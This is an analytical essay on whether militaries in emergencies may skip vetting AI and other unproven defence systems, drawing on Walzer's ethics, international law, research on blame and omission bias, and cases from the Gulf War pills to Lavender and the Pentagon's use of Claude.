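Imagine an enemy army ten kilometres from a city. It has massacred the inhabitants of the last two towns it captured. The defenders have enough missiles for three nights, but evacuating everyone would take seven. A firm offers a program that might make the missiles last a week by saving them for drones that nothing else can stop. Nobody has tried it outside a laboratory, and a proper trial would take 14 days.

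Walzer's conditions hold if the commanders have first ruled out more ordinary solutions, such as borrowing missiles from another city. But the commanders hardly need his exception. The trial would end a week after the last bus was due to leave, too late to protect anyone, so the ordinary comparison of deaths already favours using the program.

The exception would matter only if the commanders also wanted to abandon due care, for instance by running the program without warning foreign relief flights. A warning takes minutes and uses no missiles. The commanders could justify silence only if the enemy would learn something from the warning that doomed the evacuation. Even a supreme emergency therefore gives them little reason to skip precautions that take little time and few resources.

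### A long war of attrition

A state could be under nightly attack for three years and still not qualify for Walzer's exception. The front might barely move while about 40 civilians die each week, or some 6,200 over the three years. If the enemy's leaders say that the country has no right to exist, defeat might well be catastrophic, but the exception does not apply unless defeat is also close. Walzer grants that every war is an emergency, and the ordinary rules exist for that situation.

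A single week of such a war might still qualify as a supreme emergency. If the power grid were about to collapse in January and hospitals had no fuel, the danger could be both terrible and imminent. Ukraine was arguably in a supreme emergency in March 2022, when Russian columns stood outside Kyiv. By the autumn of 2026 it was harder to show that the danger was imminent, although Ukrainians had good reason to think defeat would still be catastrophic.

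A state that cannot claim the exception does not have to go back to a 26-week review. The ordinary rules of risk still allow it to hold a two-week trial, rest one battery at a time, or run a new program alongside the old one. The claim that no other means exist also becomes harder to defend each year, because a government that has been at war for three years has had time to build a test range and keep its crews in practice.

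### A rivalry in peacetime

In the last case, two states are at peace, and each suspects that the other will soon hand its missile defence to a faster AI agent. Generals in one state ask to skip vetting their own agent. The danger they fear may be terrible, but the exception clearly does not apply, because no attack is imminent and the state has alternatives, such as negotiation or a quicker testing programme.

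The generals could quote Walzer in reply. In his chapter on nuclear deterrence, he writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", and he reluctantly accepts threats against cities even though he considers such threats immoral. The generals could argue that if a rivalry in nuclear weapons counts as an emergency, a rivalry in AI should too.

His reasons do not extend to the agent. A state without nuclear weapons cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use them, whereas a state with slower software can usually offset its disadvantage in other ways. Nuclear deterrence had also killed nobody, and governments hoped never to carry out the threat. The agent would run every day, and a fault could kill people at any time. The generals would have a better case if a lead in AI could leave a rival helpless, but they would need to show that this was likely and that haste would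 prevent it.

Walzer's argument about Hiroshima also applies if each state is hurrying because the other is, since each would then be citing a danger that it helps to create. When Hegseth told American officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", he asked them to ignore the difference between this case and the other two.

The generals also could not blame the agent if it fired. In a footnote on deterrence, Walzer imagines a computer that would answer any attack on his country's cities by launching missiles at the enemy's cities, without any politician deciding to do so at the time. He still holds the program's designers and the leaders who ordered it responsible for the retaliation, because they planned it.

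### Weapons review and necessity in law

International law has no general exception for supreme emergencies, and the most relevant rules are stricter than Walzer's. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

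Article 36 of Additional Protocol I contains no exemption for urgent need, but it sets no minimum length for a review and does not require a state to publish the result, so a government can comply quickly. The review covers only whether a weapon is legal, and an interceptor that performs poorly can still be legal. But the Protocol also forbids attacks with weapons that a force cannot direct at a specific military target. Lawyers cannot apply that rule to an autonomous system without knowing how often it picks the wrong target, so they may finish reviewing an untested system on time and still have no basis for their conclusion.

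States also disagree about how much software Article 36 covers. The article almost certainly covers a program that fires interceptors by itself, but it may not cover one that only ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer accepts every proposal.

Article 57 allows for urgency. It requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. The rule can apply to air defence because the Protocol counts defensive violence as an attack. A commander who has ten minutes before drones arrive can do less than one who has an afternoon, and the law takes this into account without suspending any rule. This is close to Walzer's example of the gas company.

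The International Court of Justice came nearest to his exception in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that the threat or use of such weapons would generally break the law of war, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The opinion offers little support to an official who wants to skip a software test, because it is not binding, concerns nuclear weapons, and leaves the question open.

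A government might also plead necessity under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat this one as stating customary law. Breaking an obligation must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

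These conditions resemble Walzer's, with more protection for outsiders. But the commission explained in its commentary that Article 25 does not cover military necessity, which the treaties on war already take into account. A government could not use Article 25 to excuse a missing Article 36 review. It might use the article to excuse a different breach, such as jamming satellite navigation near a border without giving its neighbour the promised notice.

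Even there, the plea could fail because the state must not have contributed to the emergency. A government that had cut its testing staff in peacetime, or let its crews lose their skills, would find it hard to argue that the attacker alone had left it without alternatives. If the plea succeeded, Article 27 would still leave open whether the state must compensate others for material losses, so a neighbour whose airliner had crashed could demand payment.

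An army that skips only its own internal checks may break no international rule. The American waiver for urgent need is part of the Pentagon's internal rules, so the Pentagon could add Walzer's conditions and an expiry date to it.

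## Whether visible losses distort the judgment

In the worked example, a commander who counted the hidden harm at a tenth of its real size would keep running software that should be switched off. Advocates of speed doubt that real commanders make this mistake. They think commanders give hidden harm little weight because it is small, while advocates of testing think the reason is that nobody sees it. Psychologists have tested whether people judge decisions badly when some consequences are more vivid than others, though they can't say how many people a faulty program would kill.

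### Known victims and statistical ones

The people killed when a drone gets through have names and photographs by the next day, while the victims of a hidden fault in an AI system are only a number in an estimate. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested whether people care more about a definite victim even when they know nothing about that person. In a laboratory study, participants were more willing to compensate others who lost money when the losers had already been chosen than when they were about to be. In a field study, people gave more to a charity that had already picked a family from a list than to one that would pick later.

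*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports further experiments in which donors learned that people give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. The donors then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones.

Some of this research has not replicated. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the 2007 work in 2024 and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, their confidence interval ruled out identification explaining more than 0.3% of the variation. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no sign that people gave more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim"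 effect*.

The effect would apply poorly to the commander's decision even if it were reliable. When the commander decides in the afternoon, nobody knows who will die that night, so the victims of a missed drone are as unidentified as the victims of a fault. The previous night's deaths may still influence the decision, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, has better support. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. The students gave the same decision a higher rating when the patient did well.

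Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the cases online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, because a sample of 20 is tiny. A man of 55 has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead. Each participant learned that the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

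Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The difference is 1.10 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Most participants thought they ought to take the outcome into account. Even the 44 who thought they should not were influenced by it, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people.

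The city's commander has reason to worry about people who judge decisions by their results. At the threshold in the worked example, nearly every stand-down would lead to deaths and reveal no fault in the software, so these people would think worse of it. If the commander left the software on, there would usually be no bad result by morning to hold against that decision. But the experiment used a single medical case, and although participants approved less of a decision that turned out badly, they did not condemn it on average, since the mean rating stayed slightly above zero.

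### Blame for an attack

The experiments closest to air defence concern terrorism. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame scored 3.50 for an attack with a hijacked airliner and 2.90 for one with a truck bomb. The students thought the truck bomb was more likely, and their estimates of an attack's likelihood had almost no correlation with how much they would blame the government for it.

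Half the students read that an attack would kill about 50 people, and the other half about 300. The number made no difference to how much blame they assigned. If people react to 300 deaths as they would to 50, they may give a large hidden harm far too little weight even when someone has estimated it. In the later studies, each participant compared attacks with different death tolls, and blame rose with the toll. A commander who writes the two estimates side by side may therefore judge them better than one who considers each alone.

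These results only partly support the advocates of testing. People blamed the government most for the attacks they found most upsetting, whether or not those attacks were likely. Few things would upset them more than their own air defence shooting down an airliner, so they may well give that danger too much weight. They are likely to overlook deaths caused by a fault that lets ordinary drones through, because those deaths look like any others from drone attacks. An army trying to avoid blame might keep the software away from the airliners' corridor but never check which drones the software had let through.

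### Switching on and switching off

People also tend to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but could itself kill. Many participants refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the flu. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected in 2003 that the way the question was asked had exaggerated the bias.

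*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some evidence suggests that journals published positive results more readily, so the true figure may be lower. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made a decision themselves, so it may affect the commander mainly through the blame they expect.

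Which choice counts as the action depends on whether the system is already running. Suppose a dangerous system would cause 10,000 deaths, a two-week delay for testing would cause 105, and an official gives double weight to deaths caused by their own action. If the city's software has not yet run, the action is to switch it on, and the official will do so only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.53%. If it is already running, the action is to switch it off, and the official will do so only if that chance is above 2.1%. An unbiased official would use a threshold of 1.05% in both cases.

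If the chance of danger is 1%, an official with omission bias will leave the software as it is, whether it is on or off. The bias thus supports Hegseth's complaint about officials who don't act on requests for new systems, and equally supports his critics' worry that nobody will stop a doubtful system once crews depend on it.

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, tested a closely related question. Their participants judged whether a drug with known risks and benefits was acceptable. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on the market or if they felt accountable for the decision.

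War can change which choice feels like an action. After a night of attacks, residents may see an official's refusal to approve a new program as something done to them. Hegseth's counter-drone rule also makes refusal feel like an action, because an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. An army could do the same for keeping a doubtful system in use by requiring a commander to sign for it every month.

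### Officials who expect an inquiry

Participants in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment who expected to answer for their decision were also more likely to delay it or pass it to someone else when a drug not yet on the market posed a moderate or high risk, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. Accountability made them think about the problem in more complex ways, but it did not make them readier to decide.

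Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but does not always improve them. It makes some people defend their existing beliefs more stubbornly and leads others to adopt the views of the audience they answer to. A Pentagon official who answers to Hegseth's office knows what that audience wants, while one who expects a hearing about a crashed airliner prepares for a different audience. The legal scholars Stephenson and Gersen (2023) reach a compatible conclusion from political economy in *Over-Accountability*, which describes situations where accountability that works as intended makes officials' decisions worse.

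Expertise may not protect people from this. McGraw and colleagues also surveyed 293 members of a society for decision analysts, whose work involves weighing outcomes by their probability. Some rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop each of 14 attacks, and others rated how likely each attack was. All of them then set budget priorities. The priorities correlated at 0.63 with the blame ratings and at only 0.23 with the likelihood ratings. Rating blame first may have made the analysts think more about blame when they set priorities, but the result was similar when the researchers compared averages across both groups.

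In their last study, the researchers showed some participants a ranking of the attacks by likelihood. Those participants gave more of the budget to the more likely attacks, but the ranking did not affect whom they blamed or how much. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, an official can persuade the public beforehand that a two-week stand-down is sensible and still get the full blame if a drone gets through during that time.

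This research suggests that an official in the invented city who expects an inquiry will ask for one more study before adopting the software, and will leave it alone once it is running. If the engineer reports a doubt, the official may compromise by having an officer confirm each assignment, which would spread the blame.

A written warning complicates the prediction. If the engineer's report is on file, a later inquiry could trace deaths to the decision to ignore it, so the official has a stronger reason to act. The official also has a reason to discourage engineers from writing such reports, a choice nobody in these experiments faced.

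The inquiry can reduce the problem by judging people on how they decided rather than on the outcome. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to make decision makers give up on losing projects and found this to be one of the most effective. Setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, also worked. A commander could set such a target by writing down, before the software's first night in use, what evidence would lead to a stand-down.

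### Public support when one's own side is at risk

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons, including most of the military personnel in her survey. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on NSPM-11, then tested how firm that opposition was. He asked some people a neutral question and told others that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Of those asked the neutral question, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

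Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. The size of the increase is less clear. Carpenter (2016) says in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* that half the respondents remained opposed even after such framing. If so, support cannot have risen by more than 12 percentage points, and the gain came mostly from people who would otherwise have been unsure. Neither author gives a separate figure for protecting troops in this exchange.

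Carpenter also objects that Horowitz tested reasons to favour the weapons but no scenario in which they malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others. He also expected bad news about the weapons to increase opposition. His design is open to her criticism as a measure of what people really think, but it may be quite realistic as an imitation of wartime debate, since a public under attack hears a lot about the attack and little about faults in the defence.

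In a newer experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected support similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. People therefore respond to the danger of error when told about it, which suggests that hidden harm may get too little weight mainly because nobody mentions it.

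For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. In the European countries, people who distrusted Russia also tended to support it more. These are correlations, so they don't show that a threat changes anyone's mind, and none of the nine countries was under nightly attack.

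Air defence may be easier to accept than the weapons in most of these surveys, because it normally targets uncrewed drones. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in *Morally opposed?* that many Americans hold moral convictions about autonomous weapons, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially whether the weapons protect civilians. A program that defends a city would probably gain support for protecting civilians, but it could lose that support if it hit an airliner.

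### Drugs before and after approval

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long used the idea of hidden victims to argue for less caution. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, doctors may trace the injuries to it, and Congress will ask who approved it. But patients who die because the FDA delayed a good drug die of the disease they already had, and hardly anyone blames the delay. The FDA therefore has a reason to demand too much evidence.

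The agency once could not require evidence that a new drug was effective, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. Congress gave it that power in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

In medicine, deaths from a harmful drug are easier to see than deaths from delay, while in air defence under attack the deaths from delay are mostly the more visible ones. If visibility drives officials' decisions, medical regulators would tend to be too cautious and those who run air defence too hasty. But the argument only explains why a regulator might be too cautious. Showing that one is requires comparing the deaths from delay with the deaths that caution prevented.

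Regulators can also be too slow to act against a drug already in use. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 until its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. Thalidomide's injuries stood out because such deformities are rare, but the harm from Vioxx was harder to see because heart disease was already common. People killed by a drone that faulty software let through are similarly hard to pick out, because drones are already killing many others.

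### False warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning is a useful contrast because everyone involved understood what a false alarm could do. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, but fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had already taken off, though the president was not on board. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, and American bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack.

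On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the recently introduced system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for leaving gaps in his log.

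These officers had good statistical reasons to doubt the machine, so their doubt does not by itself show that people distrust a machine when they can picture the disaster it might cause. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack was 1 in 100,000 on any day, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 1% of alarms would be real. In the invented city, drones come every night, so a report of incoming drones is nearly always true, and a crew that trusts its screen may be reasoning just as well as Petrov did.

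The American officers could also compare the warning with separate sensors within minutes, but an officer who must confirm a drone interception in seconds may have only the merged picture that the software produced. People admire Petrov's doubt partly because he turned out to be right. They would have thought much worse of the same reasoning if the missiles had been real.

### Evidence from officers

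Most of the people in the psychological experiments were students or online volunteers, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Research on officers is thinner and mostly concerns trust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that American service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with AI, even in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Yet Lushenko also warns, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers may approve such systems without trusting them, so a commander's doubts do not guarantee that a system will be stood down.

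*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment on what makes officers at two American war colleges trust AI in strategic decisions. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of Australian cadets' willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons. Neither study put its participants in the position of the city's commander, who has a doubtful system already running and expects an attack that night.

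Existing evidence makes it plausible that commanders expect too much blame for a stand-down that finds nothing and too little for a fault that nobody traces, but it does not show how far this changes their decisions. No one has measured how much commanders discount hidden deaths, so the tenfold discount in the worked example could be much too high or too low.

Researchers could test whether visible losses distort judgment by running an experiment with officers at a staff college. Each officer would read about the same software and the same expected number of deaths from a fault. Half would be told that an inquiry would certainly trace those deaths to the software, and the other half that it never would. The researchers would then ask how likely a fault would have to be before the officer ordered a stand-down. With about 80 officers in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting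 an effect as large as the average in the meta-analysis on omission bias. They could also tell some officers that the software was new and others that it had run for a year.

If the officers demanded more evidence when nobody could trace the deaths, their judgment would be distorted, because the number of deaths was the same. If they demanded the same evidence, advocates of speed could fairly say that the first direct test had found no bias. But that result might not hold in a command post, because a classroom cannot reproduce exhaustion or the sound of the previous night's explosions.

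## What happened when unproven systems were used in emergencies

In five documented cases, a government at war or expecting one relied on a drug, a weapon or a program before anyone had shown that it worked as intended. Two of the five involved AI systems, which helped choose targets on the ground rather than intercept missiles. The cases are easiest to compare by the threat, the evidence at the time, the rules the government waived, the limits it set, and whether anyone finished the vetting afterwards.

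### A nerve-agent pill in the Gulf War

In late 1990 the United States expected Iraq to use nerve agents against American troops. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that muscles need to relax, so victims stop breathing. One of them, soman, makes the damage permanent within minutes, so the usual antidotes come too late. Pyridostigmine bromide (PB) binds to some of the enzyme for a few hours and protects it from soman. When the drug detaches, that enzyme works again, and a soldier who also receives the antidotes can survive.

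Doctors had prescribed PB since 1955 for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, at much higher doses than soldiers would take. The evidence that it protects against soman came only from animals, because poisoning volunteers would be unethical. Little was known about its long-term effects in healthy people who took it in the heat while handling pesticides.

American law normally requires informed consent before a person receives a drug for a use the FDA has not approved. The Pentagon argued that a soldier who refused and then collapsed would endanger the rest of the unit. On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule that let it waive consent in combat, and in January 1991 it granted a waiver for pyridostigmine bromide (PB). Each waiver lapsed after a year unless the FDA renewed it, and the Pentagon was supposed to give the troops an information sheet. About 250,000 troops took at least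 some of the pills.

Iraq fired no nerve agents at the soldiers, and the first reports on the drug were reassuring. A survey of army medical officers, published in JAMA in 1991, covered 41,650 soldiers. About half had noticed side effects such as cramps, but fewer than one in a thousand had to stop taking the pills.

Then veterans began to report lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine, a body of independent scientists, found the evidence too weak to say whether PB did long-term harm. In 2008 a committee advising the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that at least one in four of the nearly 700,000 American veterans of the war had a chronic illness of this kind, and concluded that PB and pesticides were among the causes. A 2022 study led by the physician Robert Haley pointed instead to low doses of the nerve agent sarin, which may have reached troops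 from bombed or demolished Iraqi depots.

The dispute is hard to settle because the Pentagon kept almost no records of who took how many pills, so researchers have had to rely on veterans' memories. If PB made 1% of its users chronically ill, that would be 2,500 people, a terrible toll for a drug that turned out to protect nobody. But they would be only about 1.4% of some 175,000 sick veterans, and almost impossible to identify without dose records.

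Full vetting took 12 years. In 1997 the FDA criticised the Pentagon for breaking the conditions of the waiver, including the one about the information sheets. The FDA approved PB against soman in February 2003, under a new rule that allows animal evidence when human trials would be unethical. The approval covered the drug's benefit in a soman attack and did not settle what had made the veterans ill.

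### Missile defence ordered into service before realistic tests

America's Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is meant to stop a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. Interceptors launch from silos in Alaska and California, and each releases a kill vehicle that must steer itself into a warhead in space.

President Bush announced on 17 December 2002 that the first missile-defence interceptors would enter service in 2004. North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and American officials had recently accused it of running a secret uranium programme. But six days before the announcement, the kill vehicle in the latest test had failed to separate from its rocket. Interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight tests since 1999, and in those tests the crew knew roughly what was coming and a beacon on the target helped them track it. The rocket that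 would go into the silos had not yet flown in an intercept test.

That January, Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had exempted missile defence from the Pentagon's usual process for setting requirements, so the Missile Defense Agency could field what it had and improve it later. The main limit was size, since the White House planned only a few interceptors and called the capability modest.

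In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo. An operational version first hit a target in September 2006. From the order to December 2023, seven of 12 attempts succeeded, a slightly lower rate than before the order. Later targets were harder, and the last four attempts in that period all hit, so the system has probably improved. But 12 attempts are so few that, if treated as independent trials of one unchanging system, they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 85%.

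A commander could fire several interceptors at each missile. If each had an independent 58% chance of hitting, four would stop a missile 97% of the time. But they might not fail independently. The agency began installing a newer kill vehicle that had not yet passed an intercept test. The new model failed both of its tests in 2010 and first succeeded in 2014. If a real missile had come in those years, four interceptors with the same flaw might have been little better than one. GAO found that the cost of demonstrating and repairing the new model had risen from about $240 million to almost $2 billion.

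The first test against a target of intercontinental range took place on 30 May 2017, almost 13 years after the first interceptor was installed in its silo. North Korea first flew a missile of that class five weeks later. The 2002 order therefore provided protection against a missile North Korea would not have for another 15 years, although nobody could have known that then. The danger was grave but not imminent, so it would not have met Walzer's conditions for a supreme emergency, and there was time for better tests before installation.

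### Iron Dome's trial in combat

Israel developed Iron Dome to counter a much more immediate threat. Hezbollah had fired about 4,000 rockets into northern Israel in 2006, and armed groups in Gaza were firing at southern towns. The system tracks each rocket, predicts where it will land, and fires only if the rocket is heading for an area worth defending.

Israel's State Comptroller, the government's auditor, later criticised Brigadier General Daniel Gold, the head of military research, for ordering full development of Iron Dome in 2005 before he had the necessary approvals. The developers tested the system against rockets on a range before deployment. When the military deployed the first battery near Beersheba on 27 March 2011, Prime Minister Netanyahu warned that the system was still experimental and would not protect everyone. Eleven days later, Iron Dome shot down a rocket aimed at Ashkelon.

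Practical constraints limited the system's early use. Israel had one battery at first and soon a second, and civilians still went to their shelters when the sirens sounded. If the interceptors had failed, people would have been roughly as safe as the month before, unless they had begun to ignore the sirens. The government was adding a layer of protection and had no working defence to switch off, so its decision was easier than the one in the invented city.

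By November 2012, Iron Dome had a combat record that could be debated. The Israeli army said that Gaza groups had fired 1,506 rockets in eight days, that Iron Dome had intercepted 421, and that 58 had landed in urban areas. It put the success rate at 84%. (The 421 interceptions and 58 urban landings give 88%, so the army must have used a slightly different count.) In the 2014 war, it claimed a rate of about 90%.

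Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had earlier disputed the US Army's claims for the Patriot missile, thought the true rate was below 10%. He studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails and argued that many had approached their targets from the side or from behind, angles from which an explosion was unlikely to set off the rocket's warhead. An interceptor that explodes near a rocket looks successful from the ground even if the warhead is still live and falling.

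If nine in ten of the claimed interceptions in 2012 had failed, about 380 more live rockets should have landed, mostly in or near towns, and defenders of Iron Dome asked where they were. Critics answered that police and insurance records suggested more impacts than the army admitted, and that sirens and shelters explained the low number of deaths. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian researcher, compared damage and casualties across several campaigns and concluded that the interceptors probably did much better in 2014 than in 2012. Israel could settle more of the dispute by publishing its radar data, but its enemies would then also learn which rockets get through.

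Even so, deploying Iron Dome early looks like a good decision over a wide range of possible success rates. The system could hardly make the rockets more dangerous, except through falling debris and false confidence, and every real interception was a gain. The dispute matters more for how much Israel should spend on the system than for whether Israel should have waited to deploy it.

### Lavender and the check on a few hundred names

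The stakes are reversed when a program picks people to attack, because its errors kill people who posed no threat. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had reportedly marked up to 37,000 people.

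Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that Lavender had identified people's affiliation correctly 90% of the time, and the army then authorised its wide use. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

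The Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot inspect the program or the sample, so the figures rest on anonymous testimony, though from several people.

If the testimony is right, the army at least had a measured error rate. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would put the true accuracy anywhere between about 86% and 93%, which is precise enough for most decisions. But at 90% accuracy, 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. It is unknown how many of them the army attacked.

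The sample check also compared Lavender only with the officers' own judgement, which may have shared its mistakes, and tested it at only one setting. Abraham's sources said that commanders wanted more targets and that the number depended on how low they set the threshold. If they lowered it after the check, they would have added weaker cases, and the 90% figure would no longer describe the list they were using.

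Wartime use was also unlikely to help the army correct the error. A rocket that gets past Iron Dome explodes visibly, but a strike on a house does not reveal whether the man inside belonged to Hamas. The army has published no later evaluation.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

Anthropic's language model Claude had many official approvals before it was used in war. American agencies had used it since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also held the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified data. Such approvals don't measure how often Claude would help select the wrong building as a target.

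In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's model, Claude, could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.

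The government then acted in stages. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His formal determination under the procurement-security law is dated 3 March, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the notification letter the next day, and on 5 March the Pentagon announced that the label applied "effective immediately", as KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

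Yet the government gave itself six months to stop using the product. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders in a memo of 6 March to remove it within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She warned of potentially catastrophic risks to troops. She could grant exemptions beyond the deadline, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to the memo, quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit had to show that its work was critical to a national security operation and that no alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many exemptions it granted.

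The six months from Hegseth's announcement were due to end on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving her deadline to 29 September. The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

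### How long the use went on

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to figures Kane and Chaudhry cite, so its heaviest phase ended before most of the replacement could begin. Some units moved faster, and a Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

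Accounts of when the Pentagon stopped using Claude conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last days of September or the first days of October, including to support operations against Iran. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 relayed their account in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* ("The Pentagon's problems with AI"). Both accounts could be right if Claude had been removed from Maven but not from other tools. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon confirmed that use had ended but did not explain why it had missed the deadline.

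Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said afterwards that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, the Pentagon could replace Claude without loss, but only after months of preparation.

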